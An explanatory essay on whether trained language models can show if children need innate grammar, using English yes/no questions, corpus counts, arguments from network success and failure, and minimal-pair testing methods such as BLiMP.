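# Can trained neural networks settle open scientific questions about their own domain? The case of language models and linguistics

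## The dispute about innate grammar and what a language model is

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by running the network on many examples and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's errors. A network trained on the data of a scientific domain may predict those data very well, in which case its weights must hold a good deal of information about the domain. But nobody can work out a theory just by looking at millions of numbers. This raises the methodological question of whether researchers can use such a network to find out which theory of the domain is true.

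Linguistics is a good test case because it has a long-standing open question and networks that handle its data fluently. The question is whether children need innate knowledge of grammar to learn their first language. Nativists think they do, while empiricists think general-purpose learning from the speech children hear is enough. Both camps now cite language models, the networks that produce the text in chatbots, as evidence.

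Much of the dispute has been about how English forms yes/no questions. To turn "The man is tall" into "Is the man tall?", a speaker moves the auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as *is*, *will*, *did* or *can*) to the front. At least two rules describe this move. Under a linear rule, which is based on word order, the speaker moves the first auxiliary. Under a hierarchical rule, which is based on the sentence's nested phrases, the speaker moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which comes after the whole subject, however long.

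For "The man is tall", the linear and hierarchical rules give the same result. They give different results when the subject contains its own auxiliary, as in "The man who did read the book will leave." The hierarchical rule gives "Will the man who did read the book leave?", while the linear rule gives "Did the man who read the book will leave?", which English speakers reject. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs like this to test language models. Only sentences of this kind distinguish the two rules, and the dispute is largely about how often children hear them and whether children need them.

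The disagreement is older than neural networks. Descartes and Leibniz held that some knowledge is independent of the senses, while Locke and Hume traced all knowledge to experience. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky turned this into an empirical question about children. He proposed that innate constraints, which he called Universal Grammar, limit the grammars a child will consider. Dupre's *Innateness and Language* describes how much the proposed content of these constraints has changed since then. Early versions gave the child a lot of information about possible rules. A later version, built on universal principles and a set of open settings, made the child's task easier, but only by supposing that the child knows the whole range of possible languages before hearing any. It is hard to explain how a species that acquired language recently could have so much innate knowledge. Partly for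 that reason, the current Minimalist program tries to assume little more than one operation, Merge, which combines two expressions into a larger one. On the empiricist side, Michael Tomasello has built a theory on innate abilities for recognizing patterns, paying attention and inferring what other people are thinking, none of them specific to language. Early statistical learning models, which mostly counted short sequences of words, had some success with yes/no questions but failed to generalize to new sentence types.

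### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

The main argument for nativism is that children's input is too thin to explain what they come to know. Dupre gives it a form that lays each premise open to attack. With the question rule filled in, it runs:

1. Children learning English come to know the hierarchical rule for yes/no questions.
2. They have only the speech around them to learn from, and it contains few or no sentences that decide between the hierarchical rule and the linear one.
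3. They have general-purpose learning abilities, such as noticing patterns and drawing statistical inferences.
4. Those abilities, working on that speech, could not arrive at the hierarchical rule.

Interim conclusion: something innate, beyond general-purpose learning, guides children to the hierarchical rule.

5. Whatever guides them is specific to language.

Conclusion: children have an innate endowment that is specific to language.

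Chomsky's case for premise 4 rests on simplicity. To apply the linear rule, a child only needs to notice which auxiliary comes first, and people track order in many tasks besides talking. The hierarchical rule requires notions such as "subject" and "main clause". A learner with no special preparation should therefore try the linear rule first and produce questions like "Is the man who tall is in the room?" According to Chomsky, children never make this mistake. The same reasoning supports premise 5, because notions such as "main clause" seem to have no use outside language.

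Premise 5 is more important than it may seem. Hardly anyone now believes that the mind starts as a blank slate, and even Tomasello's empiricist theory includes plenty of innate machinery. An argument that stops at the interim conclusion does not count against such a theory.

*Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* (Pullum and Scholz 2002) sets out what a defender of such an argument must establish. The defender must describe exactly what children know, specify the sentences from which a learner could work it out, and give a reason to think that a learner without innate help would need those sentences. The defender also needs evidence that children do not hear the sentences and evidence that they acquire the knowledge anyway. Pullum and Scholz found that linguists had mostly asserted that the sentences were scarce without checking. They did not dispute that, for yes/no questions,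 a learner without innate help would need such sentences, which is the claim that language models bear on most directly.

### What children say and what they hear

The best-known evidence about what children know comes from Crain and Nakayama's *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation* (1987). They tested thirty children aged three years two months to five years eleven months. One experimenter operated a Jabba the Hutt doll while another showed the child a picture and made a request such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." A child following the linear rule would say "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" Each child received six such requests.

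The children found this hard, and only 101 of their 168 responses were grammatical. The younger half got 31 of 81 right (38 percent) and the older half 70 of 87 (80 percent). So the case for the hierarchical rule depends on the kind of mistakes the children made. Legate and Yang (2002) report in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* that none of the errors followed the linear rule.

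It is less certain why children don't make this error. Crain and Nakayama mention the psychologist Steven Pinker's suggestion that children may avoid moving words out of clauses that convey information already taken for granted, and they concede that their data do not rule this out. Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008), in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, object that simple neural networks also avoid the error by tracking surface patterns in the input. A sequence such as "who watching" is very rare in English, so a learner could avoid it without any rule about main clauses.

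The dispute over what children hear began with strong claims, such as Chomsky's that a person might go through much or all of life "without ever having been exposed to relevant evidence". Pullum and Scholz searched a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text and found that the fifteenth question was a deciding sentence, with several more in the first five hundred. They found others in scripts for children's television, and three in a single recording of adults talking to a two-year-old called Nina, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" This counts because *is* has moved to the left of a subject that contains *was*. They estimated that at least 1 percent of questions are of the deciding kind. Even on a low estimate of how much speech children hear, a child would hear about 7,500 such questions by the age of three.

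Legate and Yang replied that finding such sentences does not show that there are enough of them. (This is Charles Yang, not the Xiulin Yang of the 2026 benchmark.) They counted every deciding sentence in the recordings of Nina and added an earlier count for a boy called Adam. All eighteen sentences began with a wh-word such as *where* or *what*, and none was a yes/no question.

| Recordings | Adult sentences | Questions | Deciding sentences | Share of questions | Share of all sentences |
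|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 46,499 | 20,651 | 14 | 0.068% | 0.030% |
| Adam | 20,372 | 8,889 | 4 | 0.045% | 0.020% |

To judge whether this is enough, they looked for something else that children learn at about the same age. English-speaking children stop leaving out subjects at around three, and linguists have argued that sentences with an empty *there* ("There is a dog outside") teach them to do so. Such sentences made up 140 of 11,214 in a sample of adult speech, or 1.2 percent. The sentences that teach German and Dutch children where to put the verb have about the same frequency, and children master that at about the same age too. In French, where Legate and Yang put the evidence for a comparable fact about verbs at 7 percent, children know it by eighteen months. On this yardstick the deciding sentences in Nina's input are forty times too rare. (The factor of forty compares shares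 of all sentences. The 0.068 percent that Legate and Yang print next to it is a share of questions.)

Legate and Yang's count is more convincing. A newspaper is a poor guide to how people speak to young children, and the one recording that Pullum and Scholz cited was the richest in relevant examples of Nina's 56. Yang and colleagues have since put the share at 0.22 percent, which is higher than Legate and Yang's figure but still well below 1.2 percent.

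The yardstick is less reliable than the counts. It assumes that children know the question rule by the age of three years two months. That was the age of the youngest children in the Jabba experiment, and their group got most of its questions wrong. Yang and colleagues read the same experiment as showing consistent use of the rule only from four years seven months, and a child who has longer to learn can manage with rarer evidence. The yardstick also assumes that a child learns the question rule only from deciding sentences. The absolute numbers are not negligible either. Pullum and Scholz estimated that a child hears 750,000 questions by the age of three. At Nina's rate, about 500 of them would be deciding ones, and neither side has shown how many a learner needs.

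### Why data alone never fix a generalization

Suppose the deciding sentences really are too rare to matter. Whether anything innate follows depends on what else a learner could use.

Direct evidence for a rule consists of sentences that contain the phenomenon, here questions whose subject contains an auxiliary. Indirect evidence consists of sentences that lack the phenomenon but are relevant to the rule. For example, a child may notice that *he* can replace both "the man" and "the man who did read the book", which suggests that a long subject behaves as a single unit. Negative evidence is information that something is not a sentence of the language, such as a parent's correction. The corpus counts above cover only direct evidence.

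Without negative evidence, the child has a harder problem than choosing between two rules. A third rule, which allows any auxiliary to move, is compatible with every correct question the child hears, including the deciding sentences. Crain and Nakayama similarly noted that a child who started with the linear rule and then heard a deciding sentence could add the hierarchical rule without dropping the linear one. Corrections would help, but Pearl reports in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears* that parents seldom correct grammar explicitly and that children seem to ignore the corrections they do get.

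A learner can get some of the same information from forms that never occur. Suppose that under the permissive rule speakers would use the correct and incorrect forms equally often. Each correct deciding question then has a probability of 1 under the hierarchical rule and 1/2 under the permissive one. After ten correct questions, the data are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable under the hierarchical rule. Pearl describes this reasoning as a general-purpose ability, and it lets a learner use sentences that fit both rules as indirect evidence against the permissive one.

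However much a learner reasons this way, it still needs to prefer some rules to others. For any rule that fits a finite set of sentences, there is another that gives the same result for every sentence in the set and a different result for some sentence outside it. Legate and Yang's examples for English questions include moving the last auxiliary and moving the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number. More data will rule out particular alternatives, but others will always remain. A learner that goes beyond its examples must therefore have an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it favor some generalizations over others that fit the examples equally well.

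Both camps accept that children have inductive biases but disagree about what kind. Pearl stresses that a bias can be prior to some piece of learning without being innate. For example, a child who has already learned from other sentences that words group into phrases will use that knowledge when learning how to form questions. A bias can also be innate without being specific to language, if it shapes learning about music or tools as well. Nativism requires a bias that is both innate and specific to language.

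### What a language model is

A language model is a network that assigns a probability to every possible next word (or word piece), given the preceding text. Training starts from random weights and a large body of text. The network receives the beginning of a passage, such as "Will the man who did read the", and outputs a probability for each word in its vocabulary. The training program compares this output with the word that came next in the text, *book*, and adjusts the weights so that *book* would get a slightly higher probability in that context. It repeats this at each position in the text, often going over the whole text several times.

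Nobody labels the nouns or marks the clause boundaries in the training text, and the text contains no list of errors to avoid. But the probabilities for the next word must add up to one, so raising the probability of words that occur lowers the probability of words that do not. Training therefore uses the absence of sentences in roughly the way the calculation about the permissive rule does.

Most of the research uses two designs. A recurrent network, usually an LSTM (long short-term memory network), takes in one word at a time and updates an internal state. A transformer, the design behind today's large models, draws on all the earlier words at once and computes how much weight to give each. Some studies use masked models, which predict a missing word from the text on both sides. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, doubt that masked models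 suit the study of children, who learn to produce sentences as well as understand them.

The standard measure of how well a model predicted a word is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the word in its context:

surprisal(wₜ) = −log₂ P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the word at position t, and w₁ to wₜ₋₁ are the words before it. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. With invented probabilities for the word after "Will the man who did read the book":

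- *leave*: P = 1/8, surprisal = 3 bits
- *sleep*: P = 1/64, surprisal = 6 bits
- *leaves*: P = 1/1,024, surprisal = 10 bits

The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each in its context, so the words' surprisals add up to the sentence's surprisal. Training amounts to lowering the average surprisal over the training text. Bazin and colleagues cite strong evidence that surprisal in next-word models predicts people's word reading times, eye movements and brain activity. They take this as a sign that the brain also predicts upcoming words, though the same words can be hard to predict for two systems that work quite differently.

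### Why linguists turned to these models

The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument includes the claim that general-purpose learning from ordinary speech cannot arrive at the hierarchical rule. For decades the two sides could only argue about whether this was plausible. Pullum and Scholz predicted in 2002 that serious work on learning from data would weaken the argument, since every success would show that some piece of grammar is learnable. Language models seemed to be such a success, because they pass many tests of grammar even though their designers built in no grammatical rules. Bazin and colleagues write that the models "seemingly" lack any language-specific bias. That qualifier is warranted because a network's design, starting weights and training procedure together give it some inductive bias, and nobody can tell by inspection which generalizations that bias favors.

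Researchers can also control a network's input. A complete record of what one child has heard would be extremely useful, but Chomsky once remarked that "nobody in his right mind" would try to make one. A network's training text is already such a record, and researchers can search it for deciding sentences or change it. Commercial models train on far more text than any child hears, so many researchers train smaller ones on amounts closer to a child's. They can also delete every question like "Will the man who did read the book leave?" from the text, train a new network on what remains, and check whether the new network still gives that question a higher probability than the version the linear rule produces.

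## What a network's success or failure could prove

A network's results can show whether children need an innate grammar only with further premises, and most of the disagreement is about those premises. If a network trained without any deciding questions still prefers the hierarchical rule's version of them, empiricists would like to conclude that children need no innate grammar, while nativists would like to conclude the opposite if it prefers the linear rule's version.

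### The argument from success

Let G be a piece of grammar, I the input from which a learner must acquire it, and B an innate bias that nativists believe the learner needs. The argument runs:

1. If B is necessary, no learner lacking B acquires G from I.
2. This network lacks B.
3. This network acquired G from I.

Conclusion: B is not necessary.

The argument is valid, because one counterexample refutes a claim that something cannot be done. If the claim covers all possible learners, a network is as good a counterexample as a person. Some nativists have made impossibility claims, which *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) connects to a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold. The theorem shows that for many classes of languages, no learner is guaranteed to find the right grammar from correct sentences alone. Many readers took this as proof that innate knowledge must narrow the child's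 options, although the theorem's assumptions do not fit real children.

Nativists can instead make the weaker claim that B is necessary for a learner with a child's limitations. Premise 1 then fails, since a learner with abilities that children lack might manage without B. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz give the example of GPT-3, a large model from OpenAI that could draw on an exact record of about 2,000 words at once, more than anyone can hold in working memory.

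Premise 2 is hard to establish because no network is free of bias. Kodner and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) trained several network designs on a small data set that fitted both a hierarchical and a linear rule. Transformers learned the hierarchical rule, while some older designs learned the linear one. Since the data were the same, the difference must have come from the designs, even though nobody had built either rule into them.

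The argument from success therefore depends on what B is. If B were any preference for hierarchical rules, the argument could never be made, because a network that picks the hierarchical rule when its data fit both has that preference by definition. Kodner and colleagues come close to this reading when they ask what a network's helpful biases are "if not some form of the Universal Grammar". But if every helpful bias counts as Universal Grammar, hardly any empiricist would deny that it exists. The disputed claim is that the bias is specific to language. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, note that networks are general-purpose learners in the usual sense, because their biases do not restrict them to learning language. A success would then show that a preference for hierarchical rules can come from something not specific to language.

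Premise 3 can fail because the network did not acquire G. Networks often learn shortcuts that researchers overlooked. Kodner and colleagues describe networks that answered 65.7 percent of four-option questions about pictures correctly. When researchers hid the picture and the question, leaving only the four answers, the networks still got 52.9 percent right, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

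It can also fail because the input differed from I in amount or kind. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, convert training data into years of childhood at 30,000 words a day. By that measure GPT-2, a small model by current standards, received about 730 years of language. Other differences put networks at a disadvantage, such as never seeing what a sentence is about. Millière argues that if a network learns something despite a handicap, people should be able to learn it without the handicap. This is right about handicaps, but text also gives a network help that speech does not, such as spaces between words.

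Even if all three premises hold, they show only that B isn't necessary for learning G. Children might still have B and use it. Ziv and colleagues add that B could belong to the best overall theory anyway, for instance because it also explains why unrelated languages share a pattern. A network's success removes one reason for believing in B, which is that G couldn't be learned without it.

### The argument from failure

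Nativists can reason in the other direction:

1. If any learner lacking B could acquire G from I, this network would have done so.
2. It did not.

Conclusion: no learner lacking B can acquire G from I.

This argument is also valid, but premise 1 treats one network as the best possible learner that lacks B. The network may have had the wrong design, the wrong training method or data that lacked something children get. Futrell and Mahowald describe a case where the training method was at fault. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a linear rule. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used the same data with a more realistic training task, and their networks learned the hierarchical rule. The 2018 result therefore did not prove that learners need an innate hierarchical bias.

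For this reason Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman, two computational linguists, regard a network's successes as more informative than its failures. Kodner and colleagues think the failures are more informative. One reason they give is that networks pass tests by using shortcuts, which is a fair point about any success. The other is that different mechanisms can produce similar behavior. Two clocks may look identical from outside even if only one is digital, and a network that behaves like a person may likewise work differently. But a network that fails where people succeed cannot be a correct model of them.

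The second reason applies to a different question from the one Warstadt and Bowman were asking. A clear failure refutes the hypothesis that a particular network learns as children do, but a success does not prove it. The reverse is true of the hypothesis that B is necessary, which a genuine success refutes and a failure does not prove. The dispute about innate grammar is about whether B is necessary, so Warstadt and Bowman are right about that dispute, provided the tests are good.

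### How far one result should move belief

In practice, neither success nor failure is decisive, and Bayes' rule shows how much each should count. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that B is necessary. If B is necessary, the network still has a 10 percent chance of passing the test, through a shortcut or because it has B without anyone knowing. If B is not necessary, the network has only a 40 percent chance of passing, because it may be a poor learner.

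P(B necessary | pass) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.20

P(B necessary | fail) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

A pass lowers the belief by 30 points and a failure raises it by 10. Other assumptions give other results:

| Situation | Chance of a pass if B is necessary | Chance of a pass if B is not necessary | Belief that B is necessary after a pass | Belief that B is necessary after a failure |
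|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Test with more shortcuts | 30% | 40% | 43% | 54% |
| Much better learner | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

If a network can easily pass a test by using shortcuts, neither success nor failure proves much. Failure is strong evidence only when there was good reason to expect the network to succeed if success was possible.

Evidence from repeated failures adds up only if the failures are independent. Under the first set of assumptions, five independent failures would raise the belief from 50 to 88 percent. Five failures with a single shared cause, such as the same unsuitable training method, would raise it only to about 60. The English past tense is an example. Children often over-apply the regular pattern (*feeled* for *felt*) but hardly ever an irregular one (*wang* for *winged*), and many networks since the 1980s have failed to reproduce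 this asymmetry. Kodner and colleagues suspect a weakness of neural networks as a class. Failures across varied designs make this more plausible than one failure would, though the networks also have a lot in common. Independence matters for successes too. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, give more weight to a result when networks with different designs and training data agree on it.

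### How-possibly explanations and minimal models

Suzuki and Sugawara use a distinction from the philosophy of science to describe what a successful network contributes. A how-possibly explanation shows one way something could come about, while a how-actually explanation identifies the mechanism that does bring it about. A network that learns the hierarchical rule from about as much input as a child receives provides a how-possibly explanation of learning that rule. It would provide a how-actually explanation only if children learned the rule by a relevantly similar mechanism.

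A how-possibly explanation can be valuable even when the model is nothing like its subject. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff calls a model minimal if it makes no claim to resemble anything real, and argues that such models can change how confident people should be that one thing is necessary for another. The standard example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of token on a grid and moved them according to a mild preference, such as for at least a third of a token's neighbors to be of its own kind. The two kinds ended up in separate areas. This result undermined the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, though it didn't explain why any real city is segregated.

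Minimal models have to be credible, meaning that informed people find the scenario believable given what else they know. A network trained on ten million words of conversation is therefore stronger evidence than one trained on trillions of words of web text.

Anyone can read Schelling's rule and confirm that it contains no strong prejudice, so premise 2 is obvious for his model. Its counterpart for a network is uncertain, because nobody can read the network's weights and confirm that they contain no bias toward hierarchical rules.

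The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that opacity of this kind matters less than people tend to think. As Millière summarizes the argument, scientists can use a model to understand something in the world without fully understanding the model. Link uncertainty, or doubt about whether the model accurately represents the real system, limits their understanding, but they can reduce it by collecting evidence that connects the two. The philosophers Räz and Beisbart reply that understanding also requires some grasp of the model.

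Sullivan's point is convincing for how-actually explanations. Even if researchers could follow every step of a network's processing, they would still have to find out whether children do anything similar. The point is less helpful for the argument from success. That argument can work even if the network doesn't resemble a child, but the network must lack B, so opacity is itself a problem.

### Networks as proxies for a theory nobody has stated

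Ziv and colleagues examine another way to use networks, which they call the proxy view. On this view, the performance of current networks indicates how well some other theory of human language would do, even though the networks are not good theories themselves. That other theory would be less biased toward language than Chomsky's, and it might work very differently from today's networks. It is hard to calculate what such a theory would learn from a given body of speech, so researchers train a network instead. If the network succeeds with as much input as a child gets, the theory probably would too, and if the network fails, the theory looks less promising.

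They tested eight networks on three constructions, using minimal pairs (two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not). One construction is the parasitic gap, as in "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", where *who* is understood as the object of both *talking to* and *annoy*. Adding an object after *annoy*, as in "annoy you soon", makes the sentence ungrammatical. A network passed if it gave *soon* a higher probability than *you* after *annoy*. On all three constructions, seven of the eight networks gave the ungrammatical version the higher probability in most cases. The exception was a version of Meta's LLaMA trained on nine trillion words and word pieces, about as much language as a child would encounter in 821,000 years.

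Ziv and colleagues call their criterion very lenient because any margin in favor of the grammatical version counts as a pass. But a network could know something about parasitic gaps and still fail, because *you* is a very common word after *annoy* in ordinary sentences. They also acknowledge that recent versions of ChatGPT seem to handle another of the three constructions. They suggest several possible reasons, including that the training text may contain linguistics papers that discuss it. If so, the success would not show that the construction can be learned from ordinary speech.

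They mainly object that supporters of the proxy view never say which theory the networks stand in for. This is a fair objection to anyone who uses network results to support a rival theory of how children learn. It has less force against the argument from success, because showing that something can be done refutes the claim that it is impossible, even without a complete alternative theory. Suzuki and Sugawara similarly treat networks used in this way as minimal models.

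### Whether networks are themselves theories of language

Piantadosi makes a much stronger claim in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. In the 2023 preprint, he argues that the models undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language" from generative linguists, who work in Chomsky's tradition. In the abstract of the version published under the same title (Piantadosi, 2024), he says more cautiously that they undermine strong claims for innateness. In both versions he also argues that the models are genuine theories of language.

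The claim about innateness depends on the argument from success, so it is only as strong as that argument's premises. A separate objection to the claim that networks are theories is that prediction is not explanation. Kodner and colleagues illustrate this with Ptolemy's astronomy, which placed the Earth at the center and the planets on epicycles, circles whose centers moved along larger circles. With enough epicycles, it predicted the planets' positions better than Copernicus's theory did at first, even though Copernicus's theory was closer to the truth.

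Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, describe a sharper version of the analogy, which they reject. Enough epicycles can reproduce any path at all, so the fact that they reproduce the planets' paths reveals nothing about planets. If networks can likewise approximate any pattern, their success with language reveals nothing about language. (Chomsky's related claim is that they learn humanly impossible languages just as easily.)

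The comparison with epicycles is a good objection to treating a trained network as a theory, but a weaker objection to the argument from success. An astronomer adds epicycles until they match observations already made, but flexibility alone would not let a network correctly handle a type of sentence missing from its training text, because the training data left open how to handle it.

Katzir, in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, also rejects Piantadosi's claim, and a later lecture gives one of the reasons a mathematical form. In *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation* (2026), Katzir describes the best theory H of some data D as the one that minimizes

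|H| + |D : H|

Here |H| is the length of the theory and |D : H| is the length of the data when encoded using the theory. For a language model, the second term is the total surprisal of the text. Training reduces only that term, so the training goal does not favor a short, general theory over a long list of special cases.

Futrell and Mahowald's article includes evidence that training can favor simple solutions even when simplicity isn't part of the training goal. Very large networks often do better on new cases than smaller ones, although statisticians used to expect that a learner flexible enough to memorize its data would do badly on them. Large networks apparently do well because training itself steers them toward simple solutions. But these solutions include functions that are nearly linear, and it is unclear whether this is the kind of simplicity that makes a grammar explanatory.

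Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, disagrees with Katzir about innateness but reaches a similar conclusion. Even a perfect replica of a speaker's brain, Müller argues, would be a feat of engineering and not a theory of language, because linguists would still have to work out what it was doing. Müller rejects Chomsky's claims about innateness for reasons that predate language models, but denies that the models refute Chomsky, since they differ too much from brains. Müller says only that the models' success makes innateness less plausible, which is about as much as the argument from success can show at present.

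### The middle course and its two diagnoses

Futrell and Mahowald think that language models reveal things about language but do not replace linguistic theories. They accept that children may have innate biases, even language-specific ones, but they think networks have discredited the assumption that such biases must be hard limits on which grammars a learner can consider. Networks have soft biases, which favor some generalizations without excluding the rest. They also concede that networks need far more data than children, and that a form of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument therefore remains viable.

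When their article drew some 25 commentaries, they traced many of the objections to two mistakes. They call one the String Statistics Strawman. This is the argument that language models cannot capture the hierarchical structure of language because they are statistical systems trained on strings of words, and Chomsky showed in 1957 that the statistics of strings cannot capture such structure. The conclusion does not follow, because Chomsky's target was models that tracked short sequences of words, and a system trained on strings can represent more than strings. Probabilistic context-free grammars, for example, assign probabilities to sentences using nested phrases.

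This diagnosis fits some critics, such as Bolhuis and colleagues, who call the models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and work on strings of words. It doesn't fit the strongest critics. Kodner and colleagues allow that a network might encode human-like grammar but ask for better evidence that it does. Katzir's objection about simplicity concerns the training objective, so it would stand even if networks represented nested phrases perfectly. Futrell and Mahowald recognize that many skeptics do not make this mistake, and answer them separately.

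The other mistake is the As Good As It Gets Assumption, which treats the present limits of language models, or of research on them, as permanent. Futrell and Mahowald give the example of Steven Pinker and Alan Prince, who in 1988 criticized an early network that learned the English past tense, partly because it represented words oddly, as unordered sets of sound features. They were right about that network, but later networks represented words differently.

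The warning rightly applies to anyone who infers from today's failures that no network could succeed. But it does not justify counting successes that have not happened yet, as Piantadosi did when he predicted that methods for training on very small data sets "will inevitably improve". Kodner and colleagues were right to object that nothing made this improvement inevitable.

They were too pessimistic about the outcome, though. They doubted that engineers would fully embrace small data sets, and listed the upcoming BabyLM Challenge among many efforts that had not changed the field's main course. According to Millière, the best model in the challenge's 100-million-word category scored only about 3 percent below people on BLiMP, a large collection of minimal pairs. But Suzuki and Sugawara report that many of the top models trained on the same text hundreds or thousands of times. Also, children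 have heard roughly 100 million words by age ten, but English-speaking children use many of the tested constructions by three or four.

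## Testing a network's grammar through the probabilities it assigns

Before researchers can argue from a network's success or failure, they have to find out whether it has acquired a given piece of grammar. Since a language model outputs only probabilities, they can compare the probabilities it gives to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. This comparison is reliable only when the sentences do not differ in other ways. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

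### Why probability is not grammaticality

Chomsky distinguished grammaticality from probability in 1957 with a pair of nonsense sentences. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, while "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not. Presumably nobody had ever used either, so Chomsky argued that any statistical model would treat them as equally remote from English.

That prediction was wrong. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, found that an LSTM trained on Wikipedia gave the first sentence a total surprisal of 78 bits and the second 100. The first is now so famous that the training text may contain it, so they also tested "Round excitement painted seven attitudes" and "Painted attitudes excitement round seven". The totals were 87 and 88 bits, so the network made the grammatical version only about twice as probable.

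Chomsky was still right that probability and grammaticality are different things. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) traces the mismatch to two factors: how likely people are to express a given message, and how likely they are to put it in exactly these words, mistakes included. In symbols:

P(string) = Σ P(message) × P(string | message)

The sum runs over all the messages the string might express. People on Earth have more reason to write "The moon emerges" than "The moons emerge". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 message in 1,000 is about our moon emerging, and that 1 in 100 writers expressing it mistakenly writes "The moon emerge". The error then has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If only 1 message in 1,000,000 is about several moons emerging, the correct sentence "The moons emerge" is a tenth as probable as the error.

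If two strings express the same message, the probability of that message affects both equally. Any difference between the strings' probabilities then comes from one having the correct wording and the other the mistake, which is why researchers use minimal pairs.

### Minimal pairs and crossed designs

Subject-verb agreement was an early test case. In 2016 Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg tested it on LSTMs, which showed the rudiments of the rule, according to Futrell and Mahowald. A typical test gives the network "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of *are* and *is* as the next word. Both verbs follow the same context, so its length and plausibility can't affect the result. The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular, so a network that relied on it would assign a higher probability to *is*.

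The two verbs may still differ in how common they are. Researchers can remove this difference by crossing the number of the subject with the form of the verb:

| Context | *are* | *is* |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet … | grammatical | ungrammatical |
| The key to the cabinets … | ungrammatical | grammatical |

Researchers can then compare two verbs in one context (along a row) or one verb in two contexts (down a column). Futrell and Mahowald report that on sentences of this kind, GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability along the rows after every plural subject but after only 79 percent of singular ones. People produce the right verb 85 percent of the time. Down the columns, *is* was more probable after a singular subject in every case, and *are* was more probable after a plural one in 95 percent of cases. So the subject affected the verb's probability even in the sentences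 that GPT-2 got wrong along the rows, and the row comparison made its grammar look worse than it was.

BLiMP (the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs), which Alex Warstadt and colleagues released in 2020, applies the simple comparison to many constructions. A model's score is the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence gets the higher probability. A single score makes models easy to compare, but a pair counts as a success even if the margin is only 0.5001 to 0.4999. Researchers also often average results across constructions, as Yang and colleagues note, and the average can hide a weakness in one of them.

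A more serious problem is that a model can pass some parts of BLiMP without any grammar. An n-gram model predicts each word from the previous n − 1 words by counting how often such sequences occur, and it cannot represent a subject or a clause. Yet n-gram models do fairly well on some parts of BLiMP, which does not control for the frequency of short word sequences. Neural networks do better, but a good score on those parts is weak evidence of grammar. One remedy is to test related words that are far apart. An n-gram model needs an n of at least 5 to connect *keys* to *are* in the example above, and a larger n if more words separate them. Another remedy is to run an n-gram model on the same sentences and check that it fails.

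### Asking a model for a judgment

Researchers can also ask a chatbot directly whether a sentence is acceptable. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, Johnsen (2025) had GPT-4 and a large version of LLaMA-3 rate 80 sets of English and Norwegian sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4's ratings were almost perfect on English parasitic gaps, a construction on which smaller networks mostly fail when researchers measure their probabilities. In across-the-board movement, one phrase is the object of two verbs, as in "Which book did John read and Mary review?" GPT-4 matched the expected ratings on 83 percent of these sentences in English but only 29 percent in Norwegian.

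Asking a model to rate a sentence's grammar could in principle distinguish a strange sentence from an incorrect one, which a probability cannot do. Ziv and colleagues doubt that it does. The model predicts an answer such as "yes" or "no" to a question about grammar, and they know of no reason to think that this answer draws on an internal notion of correctness. It might instead draw on what linguists have written about such sentences. Prompting is also of little use with small networks that cannot follow instructions, and those are the networks whose training data come closest to a child's.

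Johnsen's materials add to the doubt. One of the ungrammatical questions is "Had the boy who is crying will go outside?" The word *had* comes from neither clause, so a model could reject the question without knowing which auxiliary should move. Johnsen also lists "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" as ungrammatical, but later calls sentences of that type generally well formed.

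### Whether tests of human competence apply to networks

Some linguists object to both methods. They distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge despite limited memory and attention. Ziv and colleagues summarize two arguments that Danny Fox and Roni Katzir made in a 2024 paper, building on Katzir's 2023 reply to Piantadosi.

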